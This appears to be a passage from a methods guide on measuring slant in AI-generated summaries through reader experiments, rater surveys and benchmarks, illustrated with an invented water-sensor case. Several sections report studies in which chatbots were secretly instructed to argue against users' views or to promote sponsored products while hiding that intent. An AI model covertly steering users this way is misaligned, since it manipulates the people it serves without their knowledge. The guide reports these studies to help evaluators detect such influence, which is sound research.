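The rule applies to a test with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the underlying formula, in which the 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) notes that the rule also assumes the two groups have about the same variance.

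For a yes-or-no decision, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who approve. It is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25:

- To detect a shift of 8 points: 16 × 0.25 / 0.08² = 625 readers per group.
- To detect a shift of 4 points: 16 × 0.25 / 0.04² = 2,500 readers per group.

With 1,200 readers in each group, the sensor experiment can reliably detect shifts of about six points or more. If it had used 100 per group, it could have reliably detected only shifts of about 20 points or more, so finding no shift would have been weak evidence against a smaller one.

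Researchers often report effects in standard deviations so that they can compare results across different scales. The variance is then 1, and the rule becomes 16 / effect². A yes-or-no decision with approval near 50% has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the eight-point shift in the sensor case equals 0.16 standard deviations.

The evaluator may need more readers than the rule gives, because people who read the same summary tend to make similar decisions. Suppose there are 1,200 readers, 24 for each of 50 summaries. If the correlation between decisions about the same summary is 0.05, the design effect for the 1,200 readers is 1 + 0.05 × 23 = 2.15, and the interval for the shift widens from 4–12 points to 3–13.

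Asking each person for several judgments reduces the number of participants needed. Wang and colleagues needed only 278 because each one rated four products three times. But someone who rates a plan, reads a summary and rates the plan again can guess what the experiment is about. They may also stick to their first rating to stay consistent. Separate groups are more realistic for a decision that a manager makes only once.

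The evaluator should write down the analysis plan before anyone reads the texts. Four groups allow six comparisons, and with three outcomes (approval, attitude and requests for more information) that makes 18 tests. If the tests were independent and the texts had no effect, there would be a 60% chance that at least one came out significant. The plan prevents the evaluator from picking that one afterward. For the sensor case, the plan would name the AI summary against the dossier as the main comparison and the share who approve as the main outcome. It would also state the number of readers and the smallest shift that matters to the utility.

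### Default summaries and slanted ones

An experiment in which a model follows instructions to be one-sided shows how much slant can affect readers' decisions. To measure the effect of the slant that users normally get, an experiment has to use default summaries, written in response to ordinary requests.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested both kinds. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read summaries that GPT-4o had written either in its default manner, as "a historian and teacher", or with a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether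 strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the ones with a deliberate liberal slant. The default effect was 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.10 points on the five-point scale. An effect that small needs 816 readers per group under the sample-size rule, and this study had about 478, so its size is uncertain (95% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19 points). Shu and colleagues tested only two events with readers, although they found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way. If historians judged that Wikipedia's account of the strike leaned against the strikers, part of the 0.10-point shift would be a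 correction of that slant.

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, also started with default summaries, but showed readers only a selection of them. They had several models, most of them small, summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases. They also report that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary than after reading the original review.

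The wording and scope of that second result need correcting. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the experiment's 70 participants chose the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original review. That is an increase of 32 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary. But in a reply to reviewers, Alessa and colleagues say they used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The test statistic they report implies roughly 660 choices, or more than nine per person, and the test treats all of them as independent.

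Such summaries were rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes in tone for four models. Only about 4% of the product-review summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. If the other changes had no effect, a rise of 32 points in 4% of cases would raise purchases by little more than one point on average. The experiment shows that a change of tone can greatly affect a choice, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of a typical summary. One reviewer of the paper also objected that without human-written summaries for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models change the tone more often than people would.

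In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which had instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The control group saw the same 12 results without a summary, so the summary added emphasis but no new facts.

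The table shows how far each kind of summary moved readers on six-point scales, compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 | −0.35 |
| Policy support | +0.06 | −0.34 |

The harm summaries changed all three outcomes, but the benefit summaries clearly changed only attitudes. Their effects on the other two outcomes were small enough to be due to chance, although Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries changed all three. If the experiment had measured only attitudes, the two kinds of summary would have appeared equally powerful.

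Benefit summaries also had more effect on people who knew little about the topic. If the same is true of sensors, an evaluator who tests only online participants with no experience in water quality will overestimate the effect on an experienced manager. The evaluator can check this by recruiting at least some readers who work in water quality.

Wang and colleagues also tested deliberate slant with their hand-reversed summaries. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table or garbage bags for a friend. They first rated the product based on the seller's description, then read either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and then read the other. On average, the summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction on a five-point scale, but about half of the ratings did not change.

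The summary's placement made a large difference. In the study's statistical model, a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points when people read it before the reviews and by 0.6 when they read it afterwards. A positive summary raised them by 0.3 and 0.2. Negative summaries may have had a larger effect partly because people started from a seller's description, which probably leaves more room for a rating to fall than to rise. The customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. The manager in this example never opens the dossier, but if she did so after reading the summary, she might still change her mind.

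| Study | Kind of summary | Comparison | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Default and deliberately slanted | Wikipedia | 1,912 |
| Alessa and colleagues | Default, but selected for a change to positive | The original reviews | 70 |
| Xu and colleagues | Deliberately slanted | The same search results without a summary | 2,004 |
| Wang and colleagues | Deliberately slanted | The same person's earlier rating | 278 |

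Only Shu and colleagues measured what an unselected default summary does to its readers, and they found the smallest effect of the four.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All four experiments asked people to respond soon after reading the text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave registered voters from three American states a chatbot they had built and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks. Two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. The third got one secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, one of the ordinary groups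 had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert effect's 95% interval starts at zero, and the effect is barely significant only because the test was one-sided.

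The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after Velez and colleagues added prompts about economic topics to everyone's home screen. But the rarity of mentions doesn't fully explain the small effect. The researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 for people the chatbot reached, still less than a fifth of the overt one. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

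This is less reassuring for an approval decision, because the operations manager asks for the summary, reads it just before deciding, and reads about nothing else. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller experiment before the main one that matches this situation more closely. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a positive view and others a balanced appraisal. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The first figure is close to the invented 0.16 for the sensors.

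The field experiment is still a reason not to multiply a laboratory effect by the number of people who use an assistant. If half the utility's managers approve routine plans without reading the summary, an eight-point shift among readers becomes four points among all managers. The evaluator should therefore find out how often managers read the summary, and whether they see anything else before they decide.

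### How few people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows how much researchers would miss if they used the cheaper method of asking readers whether a summary seemed to push them. In the study, 2,012 people chose a real e-book to receive, using a search page or a chatbot. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were "sponsored", so an impartial adviser would lead people to a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

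| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and it is set to zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people with the openly promoting chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% of those with the concealing one. The second figure is barely above the false-alarm level, because the accuracy figures imply that about 10% to 12% of people also reported bias in the two conditions that hardly changed anyone's choice.

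People who noticed the promotion usually knew which books it favoured. With the openly promoting chatbot, those who reported bias were right about 80% of the books they named. People had more trouble becoming suspicious in the first place. Even the warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues found a related gap between influence and perceived helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, the AI summary moved a person more than the customer reviews did, yet the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the book experiment, because a text can influence readers without helping them. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than other users rated theirs, by 0.12 standard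 deviations. Readers as a group may therefore sense a slant that few of them could identify. Fairness ratings are worth collecting for other reasons, but they can't replace measuring how much a text shifts readers' decisions.

### Why a shift alone does not prove slant

A summary can change readers' decisions by correcting a mistake, so a difference in decisions is not by itself evidence of slant. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 British and American adults four scenarios designed to trigger well-known errors, such as persisting with a bad plan because of the money already spent on it. One group had no AI advice. The others could ask for it, saw it automatically, or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI advice reduced some of the errors, depending on the kind of error and the form of the advice.

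The slant may also be in the source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI browsers often summarised slanted news articles in more neutral terms. Someone who read such a summary might well reach a different view from someone who read the article, because of the article's slant. Similarly, if a sensor manufacturer had compiled the utility's dossier, a fair summary could lower approval compared with the dossier.

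Even if the dossier is fair, the eight-point difference could have a cause other than slant. Dossier readers may have missed the evidence on chlorine among the minor facts, while the summary put it first. Or summary readers may have inferred something true from the assistant's choice of words. In either case, both groups would have decided reasonably based on what they understood.

The evaluator can test a suspected cause of the shift directly. The assistant mentioned bacteria in only nine of its 50 summaries, although the panel had marked that fact as decisive before anyone saw a summary. A fifth group could read the same summaries with one sentence about bacteria added wherever it was missing. Suppose 51% of them approve, compared with 58% before. The omission would then account for seven of the eight points, with an interval of about 3 to 11. To check whether any added objection would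 have the same effect, the evaluator could give a sixth group a sentence about monthly calibration instead. If approval in that group stays near 58%, the evaluator has traced most of the shift to the missing fact about bacteria.

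## Asking people to rate balance

An experiment can show that omitting one fact from a summary changes readers' decisions, but it can't show whether the people affected by the plan would accept the summary as fair. The evaluator can ask them, but their answers need careful interpretation because readers often don't notice when a text is steering them, and because a rating depends on the rater as well as the text. Two honest surveys of the same summary can disagree if they recruit different people, show them different material or ask different questions.

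### Choosing the raters and the task

People with no stake in the plan can show how the summary reads to a newcomer, but they are unlikely to know what it leaves out. Supporters and opponents notice weak or missing arguments for their own side but easily overlook slant in their favour. Experts can apply a written standard consistently, but their ratings don't show whether anyone else will trust the text. In the sensor case, the evaluator can identify supporters and opponents by asking raters what they think of the one-sentence proposal before showing them the summary.

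Raters who see only the summary can judge its tone, but they won't notice when it omits a fact they have never heard of, and the assistant left bacteria out of 41 of its 50 summaries. The evaluator can give the dossier to a random half of the raters. If that half rates the summaries as less fair, the summaries probably left out something important that is in the dossier. All raters should see the manager's request, because a one-sided answer is appropriate if she asked for one side's case. None of them should know which AI system wrote the text.

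A rater can score one text or compare two. Scores depend on personal habits, since one person's 4 out of 10 is another's 6. A comparison removes most of that problem because a harsh rater is harsh to both texts, but it only ranks the texts. If two summaries both lean towards the sensors, raters will pick the milder one as more balanced, and the evaluator won't learn that it leans too. The evaluator can find this out by asking which side each text favours, with "neither" as an option.

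The wording of the question may matter less than one would expect. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether they approved of an AI answer, whether it was biased or fair, whether it summarised the issue and whether it included their view. The four ratings correlated strongly, so a general word such as "fair" may measure little more than overall liking. An open question such as "What would you add?" gives the evaluator something to check against the dossier.

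### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and television news examined how far Israel was responsible. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 36 minutes of that coverage to 144 Stanford students and asked them to rate it from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. The 68 pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9, and the 27 pro-Arab students gave it 6.7. Each side thought the same coverage favoured the other. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. In a review three decades later, Perloff found that dozens of experiments and surveys had extended the finding.

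Averaging over all raters hides the effect. The midpoint between the two sides' averages, 2.9 and 6.7, is 4.8, which looks almost perfectly fair, although neither side's average was close to fair. The overall average also depends on who took part. Another 49 students had mixed or neutral feelings and gave the coverage an average of 3.8, so the average for all 144 was about 3.9. If the two partisan groups had swapped sizes, the overall average would have been 5.0.

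Vallone and colleagues identified two mechanisms:

- **Different standards.** People who believe that the evidence mostly supports their side will see an even-handed account as a distortion.
- **Different perceptions.** The pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable. The pro-Israeli students recalled 16% and 57%.

After a statistical adjustment for what they recalled, the two groups still differed in how much bias they saw, so the second mechanism doesn't explain the whole difference. Asking partisans how a neutral person would react doesn't solve the problem either. The pro-Israeli students expected the coverage to turn 68% of neutral viewers more against Israel, while the pro-Arab students expected 37%.

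The neutral raters are a doubtful baseline because their ratings varied with how much they knew about the conflict. As a group, they were closer to the pro-Israeli students on every measure, which might suggest that the coverage was somewhat hostile to Israel. But only the neutral students who knew little saw such a bias, while the better-informed ones came out about midway between the two sides. Among partisans, those who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. They may have been more committed, or better able to notice what was missing, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

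The effect also requires people who care about the issue. Vallone and colleagues had tested articles about the 1980 presidential election, after it was over, before they used the Beirut coverage. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. In the sensor case, online raters with a mild preference may show little of the effect, while field crews who would lose their rounds could show a lot of it.

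Committed partisans on both sides could complain about a text that does lean, so the Beirut study doesn't support newspaper editors who take complaints from both sides as proof of balance. The study does give the evaluator a reason to report each side's ratings separately and to find out how each side rates other texts.

### When disagreement is a finding

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of how far raters agree beyond chance:

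alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 when raters always agree, and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales as well as labels. For example, two people might sort 100 summaries into "fair" and "unfair" and agree on 85, the rate at which human graders agreed in a test similar to Anthropic's. If 80% of their labels are "fair", they would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the summaries by chance. They actually disagreed on 15%, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.32, or 0.53.

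A low alpha can mean that the instructions are vague. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI answers about political news, experts who checked factual claims reached an alpha of only 0.39. Most of their disagreement was about how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and the experts could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires. Clearer rules would remove much of that disagreement.

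Clearer rules won't help if the raters hold different values. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper on method to *NewsBench*, calls this "reasonable pluralism". Under its procedure, when experts disagree in this way, a larger group considers the case and settles it by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single label per case can erase ambiguity that matters. A vote is a practical way to produce labels for training a model grader, but in a study of balance the disagreement it removes can be the main finding. If a panel splits 60 to 40 over whether a summary is fair, the evaluator should report the split.

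The evaluator can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by computing alpha within each side and then for everyone together. Suppose supporters and opponents of the sensors rate the same 50 summaries, and alpha is 0.70 within each side but 0.20 overall. The raters understand the question and apply it consistently within each side, so the disagreement between the sides is a finding. If alpha is also 0.20 within each side, the question probably needs rewriting. This check needs a range of texts. When everyone rates a single summary, alpha is zero however clear the question is, because there are no differences between texts for the raters to agree on.

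### Ten thousand Americans compare 24 models

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared anonymised answers from 24 models, in pairs, on 30 political topics. They made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each.

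*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's, and those from Elon Musk's xAI as the second most. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models close enough to neutral that the difference could be chance.

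The Democrats' ratings are the most informative because partisan suspicion can't easily explain them. The hostile media effect would lead Democrats to see the answers as unfair to their own side, yet they reported a slant in their favour. The large number of judgments makes the averages precise for these 30 topics, but a claim about political questions in general still rests on a sample of 30 topics.

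Some of what the raters detected was open opinion rather than implicit advocacy. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, one model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it. Such a recommendation is easy to recognise, so the study provides less evidence about summaries that recommend nothing.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. Raters, especially Republicans, then saw less bias. They also thought the answers were better. Harrison reports that these answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". People who see only the answer can't tell whether it has become more balanced or just sounds that way. An evaluator could check this in the sensor case by adding "this is a complex decision that requires careful consideration" to a summary with four facts for the sensors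 and two against. If more raters then call the summary fair, they are responding to the tone.

Hall describes a later round, from the summer of 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. Every major model except Gemini seemed noticeably left-leaning, with xAI's Grok now the furthest left. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that raters had judged unslanted. Hall concludes that people generally want neutral answers, not flattery. That may be right, but if the same people rated both slant and quality, some may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it.

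### Equal approval in practice

Stray and colleagues turned equal approval, one of the seven candidate baselines, into a formula and tested it with 7,434 Americans. They call the resulting dataset PARETO.

Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that answer y receives from each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

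neutral answer = the y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

If a neutral answer didn't have to be on the frontier, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral. Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls, so a frontier without gaps has just one point where the two are equal. In practice, an evaluator can test only a few answers and has to choose the best of those.

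The study covers 20 disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and a carbon tax. Stray and colleagues collected ten questions on each issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, bringing the total to 1,600 answers. Each participant first gave their own position on four issues and then rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

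| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

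Grok's default answers and GPT's balanced answers had the same gap, 0.01, but both sides preferred the balanced ones, so Grok's small gap doesn't make its answers neutral under this definition. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and came closest to meeting the definition on 12. GPT's default answers had the largest gap of any model's defaults, 0.12 in favour of the liberal side.

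Stray and colleagues produced these scores by converting a five-point scale to numbers, with "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.50 and "agree" as 0.75, so the scores are not percentages of people. Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, which they call high approval, although 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree".

On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% below their approval of an answer that took their own side, but the drop was larger on some issues. It was 26% among conservatives on abortion, and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who object to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Some of the drop could also be due to the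 quality of the arguments, because giving each side one paragraph doesn't guarantee that both are argued equally well.

Results for single issues are less certain than the averages. Each kind of answer received about 186 ratings per issue from both sides combined. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the sides are equal in size, the gap between the sides' average ratings is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. So on some of the 12 issues where the balanced answer came first, another answer could have come first by chance.

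### Objections to equal approval

People may approve of a text because it pleases them. Agreement that an answer was "fair" fell by no more than 2% on average when people read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. Stray and colleagues present this as good news for balanced models, since people lose little by using one. But it is a problem for measuring slant, because raters considered a text that argued only their side about as fair as one that argued both. A survey of supporters alone therefore could not detect slant in their favour.

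Two hostile groups can check each other only on facts that at least one of them knows. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values rather than facts, and they leave the question of whether this check makes answers more accurate to future research.

The result also depends on who counts as a side. For issues with more than two positions, Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If a population of n people is to have k sides, every like-minded group of at least n/k people should get one. The rule is based on group size rather than arguments. If 12 of the utility's 200 employees work in the laboratory, the rule guarantees them a side only when there are at least 17 sides, even though they know the most about bacteria. An evaluator who wants their objection in the summary has to use a different principle and include them for their expertise.

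Some critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group more weight per person than a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. This reply is reasonable for minorities of citizens, though it works less well inside a company, where the finance team and the field crews may be similar in number but not in influence.

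In practice, one side may be harsher towards everything it reads. If opponents of the sensors distrust any text from the utility's assistant, equal approval would require a summary that leans in their direction. Stray and colleagues recognise that one side might trust AI less. On average, the two sides' approval of their balanced answers was almost equal, so this was not a serious problem across these 20 issues, but it could be for another topic or group of raters.

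### Counting the perspectives included

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, ask how many reasonable views an answer represents, whether or not it balances them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that public debate treats as reasonable. For a single question:

coverage = views that the answer represents / all views in the window

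In one study, 1,208 Americans wrote down their own views on three questions each, voted on other people's statements and rated answers from eight models. A clustering algorithm grouped people who had voted alike. An answer counted as representing a group's view if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective.

On gun control, the algorithm found six views. An answer that represented two of them would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. If those two were the view that laws should be stricter (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed view (about 5%), coverage weighted by popularity would be 0.66. Across 60 questions, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure. All eight models' answers together reached only 0.69.

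These figures are uncertain because the groups were small. About 60 people answered each question, so a view held by 5% of them belonged to about three people. One person's mood can therefore change whether an answer counts as representing that view.

Coverage and perceived neutrality seem to be different. Seven of the models were also in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and those that seemed more neutral tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.5.

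Stray and colleagues point out that coverage can only rise as an answer adds views, even though a long list may be hard to read and one group's view may put off another group. Coverage also does not penalise invented positions, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs it with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people hold or regard as defensible.

In the sensor case, suppose the utility's staff hold four positions: install the sensors, keep manual sampling, run both, or wait for the regulator. A summary that presents the first two, plus one that nobody holds, has coverage of 2/4 and validity of 2/3. Comparing the summary with the staff's positions reveals that it omits the option of running both, which comparing it with the dossier could not reveal.

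The evaluator still has to decide what "represented" means. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changes the question in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark from whether a person would feel represented to whether the answer includes their perspective among others, and notes that this changes what the benchmark measures. A laboratory chemist who sees the bacteria mentioned in a subordinate clause might agree that the summary includes the objection but not feel that it represents the laboratory's view.

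### Experts with written standards

Surveys of the public can't show whether a text meets a professional standard. For *NewsBench*, Wilde and colleagues interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, and turned the interviews into written rules. Other experts then applied the rules to AI answers.

The experts concluded that neutrality depends on both the request and the answer, so the rules for neutrality start from the type of request. If the user asks for one side's case, the neutral response is to provide it rather than refuse. If the question contains a false premise, the answer should correct it without overcorrecting. Questions about what someone should do need balanced answers. Goldfarb and colleagues describe another rule that applies to the neutrality prompts above, which is that an answer that calls an issue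 nuanced has to support this with complex content.

The experts' agreement in applying these rules had an alpha of 0.72. They agreed less on whether a failed answer leaned left, leaned right or had no clear direction. The alpha for that judgment was 0.65, just below the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues set. Agreement among people trained on the same rules shows that the rules are clear, but it doesn't show that they are right. Goldfarb and colleagues say that a different panel might have produced different labels.

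A model grader applied the rules to about 12,500 answers from four models in May 2026.

| Model | Answers judged neutral | Direction of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for every one right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for every one right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for every one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for every one left |

The ratios are easy to misread because they leave out the answers that passed. Even if every answer Claude failed on leaned left or right, about 16.5% of all its answers would lean left and 1.3% would lean right.

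Grok illustrates how much measured slant depends on the model's version and the method. American raters judged it the most left-leaning model in the summer of 2025, PARETO participants from both sides gave it equal marks, and most of its failures under the *NewsBench* rules were on the right. These results came from different versions of Grok answering different questions, so some of the change may be real, but we can't tell how much from these three results.

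The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC also relied on professional judgment. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Two of their criteria concern slant:

- **Editorialisation:** the assistant adds words that are not in the cited source and that imply a point of view or a value judgment.
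- **Context:** the answer gives a non-expert enough information and relevant perspectives to be complete and not misleading.

The headline result, that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, mostly reflects problems other than balance. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. Missing context was a significant problem in 14% of answers, and editorialisation was less common. The last two rates are not quite comparable, because the question about editorialisation applied only when an answer used content from the broadcaster rating it.

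When asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini took its evidence from a satirical radio segment and presented it as fact. The Radio France journalist who evaluated the answer said it had "zero context, nothing". Answers to questions that call for interpretation had significant problems more often than answers to simple ones. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

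This study can't establish slant because its results don't show which side each problem helped. The raters also worked for organisations with a commercial and professional interest in how assistants treat their news. The evaluator can use the study's two criteria for the sensor summaries, but should also ask raters whether each problem helps the case for or against the sensors.

### Why the sensor summary needs a control

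In the invented sensor case, 300 supporters and 300 opponents of the plan rate the assistant's summaries. Among supporters, 70% say the summary they read is fair, compared with 52% of opponents. The gap is 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 26.

The summaries may not account for the whole gap. Opponents may distrust the assistant or the managers who use it, and might have marked down any text about the plan. To test this, the evaluator needs a control text. The expert panel writes one with three facts from each side, matched for importance, and another 300 supporters and 300 opponents rate it.

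| Text | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's summaries | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| The panel's control text | 68% | 57% | 11 points |
| Mirrored summaries | 61% | 57% | 4 points |

The control text has a gap of 11 points, which leaves 7 for the assistant's summaries. The interval for those 7 points runs from about −4 to 18, so they could be due to chance. The interval is wide because subtracting one gap from another combines the noise from all four groups. The evaluator would need about 1,500 raters in each group, instead of 300, to detect a 7-point difference reliably.

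The mirrored summaries from the decision experiment, which lean equally far against the sensors, are a more efficient control. If raters respond equally to a lean in either direction, two sums separate the effect of the lean from the gap that remains without it:

effect of the lean = (18 − 4) / 2 = 7 points

gap without any lean = (18 + 4) / 2 = 11 points

The estimates are the same as before, but the interval for the lean is now about 1.5 to 12.5 points. The two versions differ by twice as much as the assistant's summaries differ from a balanced text, so the same number of raters gives a more precise estimate. The evaluator also doesn't need anyone to certify a text as neutral.

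The remaining 11 points may reflect a reasonable objection rather than prejudice. All three texts present sensors and manual sampling as alternatives, and some opponents may want to run both. Their answers to "What would you add?" would reveal this. But if the 11 points come from general distrust, equal approval is a poor baseline for this summary. A lean of 0.25 accounts for 7 points, so closing a gap of 11 would take a lean of about −0.4, and the assistant would have to slant its summaries against the sensors by more than it now slants them in favour.

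## Using classifiers and model graders

A utility can't recruit 600 raters every time the vendor updates its assistant, but it can have a program grade 1,000 summaries in an afternoon. The program tends to make the same mistakes on every text, so grading more texts doesn't average them out. Most of the work in automated grading is measuring and correcting for those mistakes.

### Three kinds of automated measure

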